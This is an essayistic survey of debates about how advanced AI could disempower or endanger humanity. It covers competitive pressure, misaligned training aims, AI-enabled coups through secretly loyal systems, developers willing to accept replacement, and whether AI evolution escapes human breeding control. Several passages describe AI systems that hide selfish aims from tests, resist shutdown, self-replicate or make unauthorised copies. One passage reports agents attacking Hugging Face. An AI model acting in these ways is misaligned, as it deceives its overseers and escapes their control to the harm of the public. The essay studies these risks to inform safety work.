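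Two years earlier, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described another slow catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of the essay, he argued that machine learning will improve people's ability to "get what we can measure". Developers can more easily train a system towards a goal they can measure than one they can't. For example, a city can count reported crimes more easily than actual ones. If it rewards an AI system for lowering that count, the system may discourage victims from reporting crimes. As such systems become more powerful, society could keep improving on its chosen measures while losing what they were supposed to track.

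Critch's catastrophe starts with pressure on companies, and Christiano's with the difficulty of telling AI systems what people want. Competition would make Christiano's problem worse, because a company that waited for a better measure of what people want could lose to one that used a crude measure immediately. In both accounts, people may notice the problem only after they have delegated a great deal. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from taking it back. But Christiano disputed Critch's story because an AI workforce that served people would not try to stop them.

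### Does this require misaligned AI systems?

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked why companies would maximise production if their AI systems served the shareholders. He agreed that such a company would automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But he argued that the shareholders could still decide how to use the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, the company's AI systems would work as hard to secure them as they had worked to build factories. Since the shareholders in Critch's story die, Christiano concluded that their systems must have failed them.

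Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, a board of directors at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that it will then serve the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because other companies are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano answered that it is a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting from what the owner really wants, and that a well-aligned system would not need such frequent checks.

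This dispute is partly about the word "aligned" and partly about whether an owner can get good service from AI at every step and still help to cause something the owner would hate. A simple calculation shows that this can happen. Suppose that each of n companies can gain g by letting its AI systems act unchecked, and that each company that does so adds 1/n to the probability of a catastrophe in which every owner would lose D. An individual owner then expects a net gain from letting the systems act unchecked if g is greater than D/n. If g is 2 and D is 1,000, this is true whenever there are more than 500 companies.

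With a thousand companies, each adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, which gives its owner an expected loss of 1 and a gain of 2. An AI system that cared only about its owner's payoff would recommend taking the risk, and could do so while explaining the danger truthfully. If every owner took the advice, the catastrophe would be certain, and each would lose 1,000 to gain 2. With only ten companies, each owner would have an expected loss of 100 for the same gain, so each company would keep its AI system under control. In this example, the failure happens because there are many independent owners with no agreement among them, so serving each owner better would not prevent it.

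The AI risk researcher Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that an agreement is feasible because few actors matter. In 2021, he put the output of the United States at over $20 trillion and that of China at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. Such powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They have also avoided nuclear war with each other. Shulman expected their leaders to stop unregulated competition if honest AI advisers told them it would kill everybody, including the leaders themselves.

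Critch was less confident, giving a probability of at least 10% that two or more cultures would race this century to reduce their control over AI until people died out, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. He did not derive these figures from a model. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, although he thought they probably would not.

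Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much companies gain by ignoring human values. Critch worried that a group devoted only to efficiency could dominate one country and force others to imitate it. Christiano saw no reason for such a group to win, because people who care about human welfare can also invest to gain influence, an idea related to strategy-stealing. He estimated that if one person saved 95% of their income and everyone else saved 99%, that person's share of world wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by about 31%.

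Critch also suggested that production-minded parts of rival societies might cooperate better than the societies do. Christiano asked for an example and pointed out that a US company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would normally do worse. Critch did not identify an advantage large enough to answer this. But the thousand-company example does not depend on such an advantage, because even owners who value human welfare can be tempted by a small private gain when most of the harm falls on others.

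Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that aligning AI to individual users is not enough. He regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers achieve this alignment, because people would voluntarily give AI more and more power. Kulveit and colleagues agree that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Christiano's objection still matters for their argument, because systems that serve their owners well would make many of the scenarios they describe easier to prevent. The owners could learn what was happening and would keep the power to act on it.

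### Warnings, votes and shares

One objection to the systemic argument is that honest AI systems would warn people in time. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI will work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to supervise it closely. That is a good answer to anyone who relies on human inspectors, but honest AI systems could do much of the inspecting themselves. The calculation about a thousand companies is a better reply, because each owner in it receives an accurate warning and still has no reason to act on it alone. A company's AI system also works for the company, so it could warn the directors that automation threatens the public and then help them defeat a law that would slow automation.

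Kulveit and colleagues expect voting and share ownership to give people less influence once institutions no longer depend on them, even if those rights remain. Some evidence suggests that votes without economic power already have limited effect. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and found that when the majority disagreed with economic elites, it generally lost. Researchers can dispute that interpretation, and the finding also partly weakens Kulveit and colleagues' argument by casting doubt on their assumption that institutions are fairly well aligned with people's interests to begin with.

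Much depends on whom the AI systems in government obey. If they followed the law, an elected parliament could control them more completely than it controls human officials, who may delay or evade its instructions. But if they obeyed whoever held office, a president who lost an election could order them to keep him in power, and no soldier or clerk could stop him by refusing. Shareholders' power also depends on whom these systems obey, because shareholders need courts and police to enforce their property rights. People could therefore keep their formal power after their labour was no longer needed, but only if they settled who commands these systems while they still had the leverage to do so.

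### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises gradual scenarios for treating technology as the main driver of events. He objects that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* always reinforces the danger. He thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* extends present trends into the future and depicts a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He would expect some people to organise against AI, others to organise in its defence, and countries to adopt it at different speeds.

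Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they expect to happen. If customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of powerful AI might cause strikes, bans or conflict before anyone builds it. He calls a sudden social change caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI as well as from AI itself.

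Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate against it, and Critch includes people who demand a shutdown in one of his stories. But these authors spend much more effort explaining how opposition could fail than how it could succeed, so he gives good reason to doubt that a smooth decline is the most likely course. He does not show that opposition would protect people. A backlash in one country might only move AI companies to another, and a conflict between states could lead their armies to hand over more decisions to AI.

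Other critics accept that people might gradually lose influence but question whether this would be an existential catastrophe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* called it a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself", and cited the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger in support. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors conceded that the paper says little about how the process relates to an AI takeover. The writer was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a takeover more likely. People who had already handed over their factories, armies and government offices would have fewer ways to resist AI systems that turned against them.

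Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that people could go extinct without a takeover if they became unable to obtain the land, energy and materials they need to survive. Losing influence would not be enough to cause this, since people with small but secure incomes could live well in an economy they did not control. Kulveit and colleagues would still count that loss of control as enormous, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards ends it chose.

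## The case that the danger lies in the aims of developers and their systems

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that could happen without any person or machine wanting it. Other writers think the greater danger lies in the aims of particular people or AI systems. Some expect an AI system to acquire harmful aims through a technical failure. Others fear a leader who uses obedient AI to seize a country, or developers whose moral views allow them to accept a world without people. Each of these three dangers depends on the aims of a particular person, group or system, unlike the danger in Critch's production web.

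### A harmful system with a well-meaning maker

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot choose a modern AI system's aims directly. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour once the system has new options. They compare this to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food. People developed a taste for sweetness, which they can now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

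A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people at almost every mental task, could pursue an unintended aim in ways people could not resist. It could have reason to harm people without hating them, because most aims are easier to achieve with more energy and material, which people also use, and because people might try to switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would get only one attempt, because tests on a system too weak to overpower its makers reveal little about one that can, and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

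Unintended aims from training would defeat good intentions even without competition. If kind people ran a company with no competitors, investors or deadline, Hendrycks's selection argument would lose most of its force. Yudkowsky and Soares would still worry, because the company could not see what aims it had trained into its system. In the Price equation, competition acts through the selection term and a training failure through the transmission term. A company in a race would suffer from both, since it would have less time to look for unintended aims.

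Some people who build these systems share the worry. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everybody within a decade at more than 10%, though this figure is a personal judgement. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes him as saying that Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His statement is good evidence that a developer can mean well and still lack a solution.

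Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, treat the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for catastrophe and object that nobody could prove it wrong. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Their objection has some merit, because if good behaviour in a weak system is not counted as evidence, no reassuring result can refute the argument, although worrying results can support it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is evidence that training does not yet reliably produce the conduct developers want, but it is much weaker evidence that a more capable system would have aims incompatible with human survival.

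### Rulers who no longer need followers

Suppose developers solved that problem and AI systems did exactly what their owners asked. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could then use AI to take over a state. Their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, points out that even dictators currently need soldiers and officials, who might refuse to cooperate.

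If a hypothetical plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 13%. If AI does the work of 95 of them, that chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but each person AI replaces is one fewer who might refuse or talk.

A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him. A developer could also create such loyalty secretly, by training a system that appears to serve the army but will obey somebody else at a decisive moment. Inspectors might miss this loyalty because, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, nobody can read a system's aims from its numbers. If AI systems help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass to systems whose buyers have never heard of the person who planned it.

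Davidson and his co-authors also describe a route to a coup that doesn't require a loyal army at the start. A few people could keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup. This could happen if one AI project were far ahead of the others, or if only a handful of people inside a project had access to its strongest systems. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies the leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable systems), heads of state and military officials as most likely to attempt one, and says established democracies are vulnerable too.

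Copies of one model would tend to all obey an order or all refuse it. A hidden loyalty in the model is therefore more dangerous than a disloyal general, but a model trained to refuse unlawful orders could also deny a plotter the whole army. This protection would last only as long as the plotter could not retrain the model.

A human coup could also end in an AI takeover. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a plotter using AI systems to seize power would have to trust them and could not easily use people to control them. If those systems had aims of their own, the plotter would have removed the people best placed to stop them.

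### Developers who might accept replacement

Three years after publishing his selection argument, Hendrycks (2026) argued in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy AI systems. Utilitarians judge an outcome by its total wellbeing and count everyone's wellbeing equally. By that standard, if AI systems can be happy and can exist in far greater numbers than people, their happiness could outweigh everything humanity stands to lose.

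Hendrycks imagines a public vote to limit AI's power and keep people in charge. Utilitarian developers might see this as "lock-in", a permanent loss of the larger future, and release AI systems able to take control. They could do so without wanting people to die, as long as they thought the risk was worth taking.

The conclusion depends on what else a utilitarian believes. Suppose she values a future under human control at 1, a universe of happy AI systems at 1,000 and a universe of suffering ones at −1,000. If handing over control leads to the happy universe with probability q, to the suffering one with probability r and otherwise to nothing of value, its expected value is 1,000(q − r). She should hand over control if q exceeds r by more than 0.1 percentage points. A small chance of the happy universe could therefore justify a very large risk, but only if she has reason to think that universe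 more likely than the suffering one. The comparison also changes if people can keep control now and create happy AI systems later, because that makes the future under human control worth far more than 1.

*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports part of Hendrycks's reasoning. It argues that utilitarianism favours delaying AI for safety only under further assumptions, for instance that AI systems will not be conscious in a way that matters or that misaligned ones will cause immense suffering. So Hendrycks is right that a utilitarian could accept human replacement, but he has little evidence that people with power over AI do accept it.

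Much of what Hendrycks reports about named people concerns their social ties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shared a house in 2016 with Holden Karnofsky, a founder of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on its models' character, was once married to William MacAskill, another founder of the movement. These ties don't show whether any of them is a utilitarian, let alone whether they would gamble with extinction. Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of them would endorse such a gamble.

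He also cites Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are one researcher's estimates, and they describe the profession rather than the few people who run the leading companies.

Hendrycks calls people who hold the second view accelerationists, and the frankest statements he quotes are theirs. The computer scientist Rich Sutton said that human extinction "would be OK" if humanity were really holding the universe back. Accelerationists of this kind want selection to continue unchecked, so designers' intent would reinforce selection pressure. Yet Hendrycks considers utilitarians the greater threat, because he thinks they have more influence and their view sounds kinder.

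In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that he is "pretty happy" to give AI systems that do not share human preferences legal standing and some control of the future, much as he would give some control to human children. Anyone who believes that competition favours AI could expect the human share of control to shrink, though sharing control is not the same as accepting extinction.

Two of the people Hendrycks quotes as supporters of handing control to AI have worked at Forethought, a research organisation, not at an AI company. One is Tom Davidson, first author on *AI-Enabled Coups*, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by one person, not with democracy. The quotation fits Davidson's fear of dictators at least as well as a wish to see people replaced.

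The other is Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog. He wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and he thinks this would be much better than retaining human control. But in replies to readers on Forethought's newsletter, he makes this conditional on first having guarantees that the systems reason well about morality, and he accepts that some ways of handing over control might be really bad. One reader objected that whoever could rewrite the AI's mind would capture every institution at once. Adelstein answered that systems under the sway of giant corporations or states would presumably not be virtuous. The reader replied that an owner could make them virtuous, wait for the public to hand over power, and then take control of them. This is the hidden-loyalty problem again, which making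 the AI virtuous does not solve.

Hendrycks is more convincing when he says that a small team's moral views can affect many people. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the 20,000-word constitution that sets out the values of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic uses the document directly in training. Such a document is better evidence of the values a company is trying to instil than anybody's friendships are, although training may fail to produce those values.

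Instead of utilitarianism, Hendrycks recommends common-sense morality and a formal theory that he thinks tracks it, set out in *Eigenism* (2026). Under this theory, an individual's concern for others should depend on how closely connected they are. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, written before the essay on utilitarians appeared, Adelstein points out that the theory measures connection by similarity and divides concern among copies. This implies that killing everyone on Earth would not necessarily be bad if copies of them existed elsewhere. A more immediate problem is that the theory is also meant to settle what an AI has reason to care about, and an AI that applied it might care more about systems like itself than about people.

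### Few companies and real choices

Accounts that blame particular actors share the argument that very few companies can build the most capable AI, whereas markets with thousands of sellers may punish anyone who departs from the average. In highlights from an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, reposted in *News You Can Use* (2025), Davidson says the computer chips for a frontier system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He thinks a tiny group, possibly one person, could gain extreme control over how the technology is built and used.

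A company with few rivals also bears more of the harm it causes, which is why the owners in the earlier example kept their AI systems under control when there were only ten companies. If a handful of people make the decisions, their judgement and willingness to reach agreements matter a great deal.

A company that is far ahead has more room to be cautious. Suppose it leads its nearest rival by twelve months, and caution slows it to three-quarters of the rival's speed. The rival gains three months a year, so the company can stay cautious for four years before it loses the lead. With a two-month lead, it can do so for only eight months. A leader's good intentions can therefore matter greatly or hardly at all, depending on the size of its lead.

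Incentives also have no effect until somebody acts on them. Even if competition encouraged Uber to switch off its car's emergency brake, engineers had to do it, and they might have refused.

### If somebody else ran the company

Proponents of the systemic view reply that replacing the people leaves the incentives in place. A chief executive who slows down may lose customers, staff and investors to one who does not, and a board that wants growth will look for a successor who provides it. Selection then works on leaders as well as on AI systems. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His resignation drew attention to the danger but did not remove either company's reason to continue.

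Developers' fear of their own product supports this reply. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the heads of AI companies are sincere when they warn of extinction, since they gave the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right, indifference to human survival does not explain why they build the technology. Anthropic points to its rivals. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes the company's concern that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic might be using its rivals as an excuse, and Mint's columnist finds the reasoning circular. But other companies with the same fear could reason the same way, and their leaders' good intentions would not end the race.

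The actor-centred view is right when one decision, such as a coup or the release of a system that nobody can recall, can settle the outcome before competitors have time to respond. It is also right about a company with a large lead or a government that buys most of the systems. The systemic view is right when caution has to continue for years, margins are small and a replacement is always available. It explains why companies keep cutting the number of people who check an AI's work better than it explains why a particular general would want to rule.

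A single company run by someone willing to take a catastrophic gamble may be enough to cause disaster, so the risk rises with the number of companies. If each leading company has an independent 5% chance of being controlled by such a person, the chance that at least one is would be 23% with five companies and 64% with twenty. Choosing leaders carefully is therefore a reasonable protection while there are few companies, but becomes a poor one as they multiply.

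### Remedies that work against one another

Technical alignment is the natural remedy for systems with unintended aims, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect developers to achieve it in time. They want an international ban on building superintelligence. They think it makes no difference who builds it, as their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies. Although they locate the danger in the machine's aims, their ban would apply to every competitor.

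Alignment to an owner's wishes could make a coup easier, since a perfectly obedient system would also help someone plotting one. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend checks on the people in command. They say AI projects should enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to frontier systems with several parties. They also say governments should increase oversight and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers, so that secret loyalties in one supplier's systems could not give anyone control of the whole state.

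A government that funds five rival developers to guard against a coup could intensify the competition that leads each of them to neglect safety. It could avoid some of that added competition by instead giving courts, legislatures and outside auditors access to the few frontier systems that already exist, which spreads knowledge and control without adding a developer.

Public ownership has the opposite drawback. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* calls for it out of distrust of the people who run the industry. A single public developer would have no domestic rivals, but the strongest systems would be controlled by a government whose head is among the people most likely to misuse them. Hendrycks's proposal carries a similar risk. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government could block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" within the companies.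 Officials would have to identify beliefs that people can easily hide, and might remove the employees most willing to refuse an unlawful order. A rule against releasing dangerous systems without permission would apply to utilitarians, accelerationists and careless people alike, and nobody would need to examine their beliefs.

Such rules also keep a cautious company from falling behind, because its competitors must obey them too. Zeteo describes a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let US regulators block a model's release if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It interprets the threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people. A more basic limitation is that the rule takes effect at release. A plotter inside a company could use a model that is never released, and a system with unintended aims might escape during testing.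 Preventing either would require inspectors inside the companies during development, and someone outside the government's chain of command to oversee the inspectors.

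## The case that people breed AI systems as they breed animals

Rules about which AI systems companies may release also affect which systems multiply. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that people already control which systems multiply, much as farmers control which animals breed, so Hendrycks has no good reason to expect selfish AI. They grant that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions of variation, differential fitness and heredity. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many gentle and obedient dogs.

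Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that AI will evolve, then predicts its character from evolution in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. In an appendix, he says he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves, but they think it greatly affects which traits spread.

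### Degrees of Darwinism

To compare kinds of evolution, they borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension is a feature that evolving populations have to different degrees, such as how accurately offspring copy their parents, or how much success depends on an individual's characteristics rather than luck. A population's position in the space shows how closely it resembles a textbook case of Darwinian evolution. Empires are a marginal case because successful ones grow but have no clearly defined offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply without mutating.

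Natural selection works best when copying is accurate but not perfect. Cells make about one error in every 100,000 letters of DNA they copy, then repair at least 99% of those errors. Computers occasionally make copying errors too, but designers can also change an AI system on purpose. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not say which source of variation will dominate, or whether the changes will be small or large. Organisms mostly evolve through small modifications, whereas engineers can scrap a design and start again. Aircraft designers, for example, can use aerodynamics to rule out many designs that would not fly.

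Lineages also mix more in technology than among animals. An animal inherits its genes from one or two parents, but an AI company can borrow ideas from any rival, especially one that publishes its models. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" as lineages mix like this. That seems doubtful, because bacteria exchange genes too and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. Borrowing makes it harder to say which lineage has won, but it could help a profitable trait spread faster.

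They consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. People can influence both which variants appear and which survive, and influence over survival matters more. Even if new designs arose at random, a selector with foresight could discard the dangerous ones.

### Control over reproduction

Charles Darwin introduced natural selection by first discussing animal breeders. Some breeders followed a plan, while others changed their animals unintentionally, by favouring certain individuals. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are much more fully domesticated, because developers decide which ones to launch, change or abandon. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies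 of itself that competed in the wild. Some developers use evolutionary methods to search for better designs, but they still make these decisions.

Dogs show that harsh selection can favour docility. People often killed dogs that attacked them, or prevented them from breeding, so aggression reduced a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for dominance. But they warn that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could similarly select AI systems for killing efficiently.

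They also criticise calling something selfish when that only means it spreads successfully. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people who find the ears cute breed more spaniels. One could say that the spaniel's genes manipulate people by giving it those ears, which is true in a sense, but this adds nothing to the explanation and doesn't tell us whether the dog will turn on its owner. The same objection applies to Hendrycks's broad definition of selfish behaviour.

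Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that living things value survival because they must constantly obtain food and repair themselves, and natural selection eliminated those that failed. A language model produces answers for people, while data-centre staff keep it running. If the electricity failed, the model would stop without trying to restore the supply. Heylighen thinks AI is selected for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter its users. In his view, the danger is that chatbots confirm people's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions, and he cites cases in which users developed psychosis or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them in this way.

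This explains why an AI system might be obliging, but an obliging system can help a fraudster as readily as it helps anyone else. A system might also resist a shutdown in order to finish a task, even if it did not value its own survival. Heylighen rejects the general form of this argument because no computer could work out all the consequences of pursuing a goal in the real world. But an agent would not need to work out all of them to notice that it cannot finish a task once it is switched off.

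### Aeroplanes and reactors

Boudry and Friederich recognise that competition can produce results that no company intended. They look at aviation and nuclear energy to see whether it must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer. The terrorist bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear energy is now one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, though critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety.

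These examples show that competition and safety can coexist, but not that competition alone makes products safe. Boudry and Friederich attribute the improvement to regulation and liability as well as customers' preferences. Airline passengers also have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because a crash could kill them, whereas a company that buys a ruthless AI agent may keep the profits while other people suffer the harm.

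Boudry and Friederich also discuss the fact that nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general AI system could cause harm in many ways that nobody has foreseen. They answer that a system with many uses will also face many kinds of test, so people will select it according to many safety requirements. This is plausible for harms that testers think to look for, but it does not help with the unforeseen ones.

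The other difference is that engineers understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand the inside of an AI model. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA. But in their own example, breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene. People can withdraw a bad potato after somebody falls ill, but they might not get that chance with an AI system that could copy itself or disable its controls.

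### If AI systems went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems reproduced without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, some would probably evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They doubt that this evolution would stay blind for long, because an intelligent system could plan its own successors. That offers people little comfort, since the system would choose those successors for its own purposes.

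Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks it plausible that somebody will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the feral ones. He observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a parasite usually needs its host, and an AI system would stop needing people if machines could supply its electricity and repairs. Boudry's better argument is that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. This competition would protect people as long as the domesticated systems remained loyal and capable enough.

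Britain's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that models were getting better at skills related to self-replication. It found no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic issued a more urgent warning in October 2026 that small models might be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility worth considering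 but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) published a letter by Boudry about Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. The letter condensed his essay about the brooms. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thought the three had overstated how close it is.

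One of their examples was the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the resulting versions. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions have offspring. In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and have made unauthorised copies. They concede that these abilities did not come from evolution, but argue that the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Boudry is right that people still control the selection, but the systems could still become better able to escape it.

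They also disagree about whether intelligence makes control harder. Boudry notes that people have selected chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves, while an AI agent may have access to money, files and other computers. Müller and colleagues argue that useful systems are often harder to control. They also say that breeders can judge AI only by its behaviour. In *What Does AI Want?*, a response to their reply, Boudry says this was true of nearly all breeding before modern genetics, though he agrees that it carries some risk.

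Deception raises a similar difficulty. Boudry and Friederich had already considered the argument that an AI system could hide its selfish aims so that people will copy it. They called this argument nearly circular, because the system must be selfish before it has a reason to hide anything. They added that a Darwinian explanation would require deceptiveness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry also thinks that apparent deception in language models mostly reflects their skill at continuing stories, and that companies respond by retraining them. Müller and colleagues answer that deception could give AI systems leverage over people whether it came from evolution or training.

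Suppose developers produce 1,000 candidate systems, of which 900 are docile, 90 are openly selfish and 10 are selfish but behave well in tests. The developers discard the 90 they can detect. The selfish share falls from 10% to 1.1%, but the tests cannot detect the 10 that remain. Their share will then grow only if they are copied faster than docile systems once in use, for instance because they make their owners more money. Boudry and Friederich are right that passing the test does not create a steady evolutionary trend, but one hidden system could do great damage without one.

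Boudry denies that present systems have goals of their own. He says a language model does nothing until somebody gives it a task, and its survival doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. One reader of *What Does AI Want?* cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and argued that competence at its task is enough for a system to act against people, even without malice. That seems right, so whether AI has real goals matters less for safety than Boudry suggests.

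In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues say he misunderstood them, and that they meant scientists already knew how new animal diseases could reach people and stricter rules could have limited the danger. Boudry doubts that anybody knew every route, and expects the emergence of feral AI to be just as hard to foresee. If he is right, rules aimed only at known routes will miss others, but this unpredictability is also a reason to be cautious about releasing such systems.

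Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think society could collapse, Müller and colleagues want governments to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry responds that precaution can also kill. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. He allows that irreversible catastrophes may deserve special treatment, and he and his critics both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, the most dangerous case.

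In a separate letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators judge whether a system is moving beyond human control by examining the whole system in use, including the tools and memory around the model. Inspectors would check whether it can create new copies, pass on changes, generate variants, undergo selection, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. Developers would keep records of each lineage. They could not release a system that acquires cloud computing or deploys itself without supervision, and they would have to be able to revoke every variant.

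Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers. Besides the two prohibitions, they list safeguards such as running agents in isolation, keeping independent logs of risky actions and testing whether a shutdown works. Such rules may still be useful, because an inspector can more easily check whether an agent has permission to rent a computer than whether it has hidden aims. Their proposal could warn of a shift from a breeder setting to an ecosystem setting. But a company could meet all these requirements and still sell an agent that cheats other people for its owner.

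### What breeders choose

Many AI systems have more than one breeder. When a company publishes a model's weights, users, hobbyists and rivals can modify it and decide which versions to copy. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that these people are still breeders, even though their tastes differ. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and often without conscious decisions. He thinks the variety of breeders' tastes makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish.

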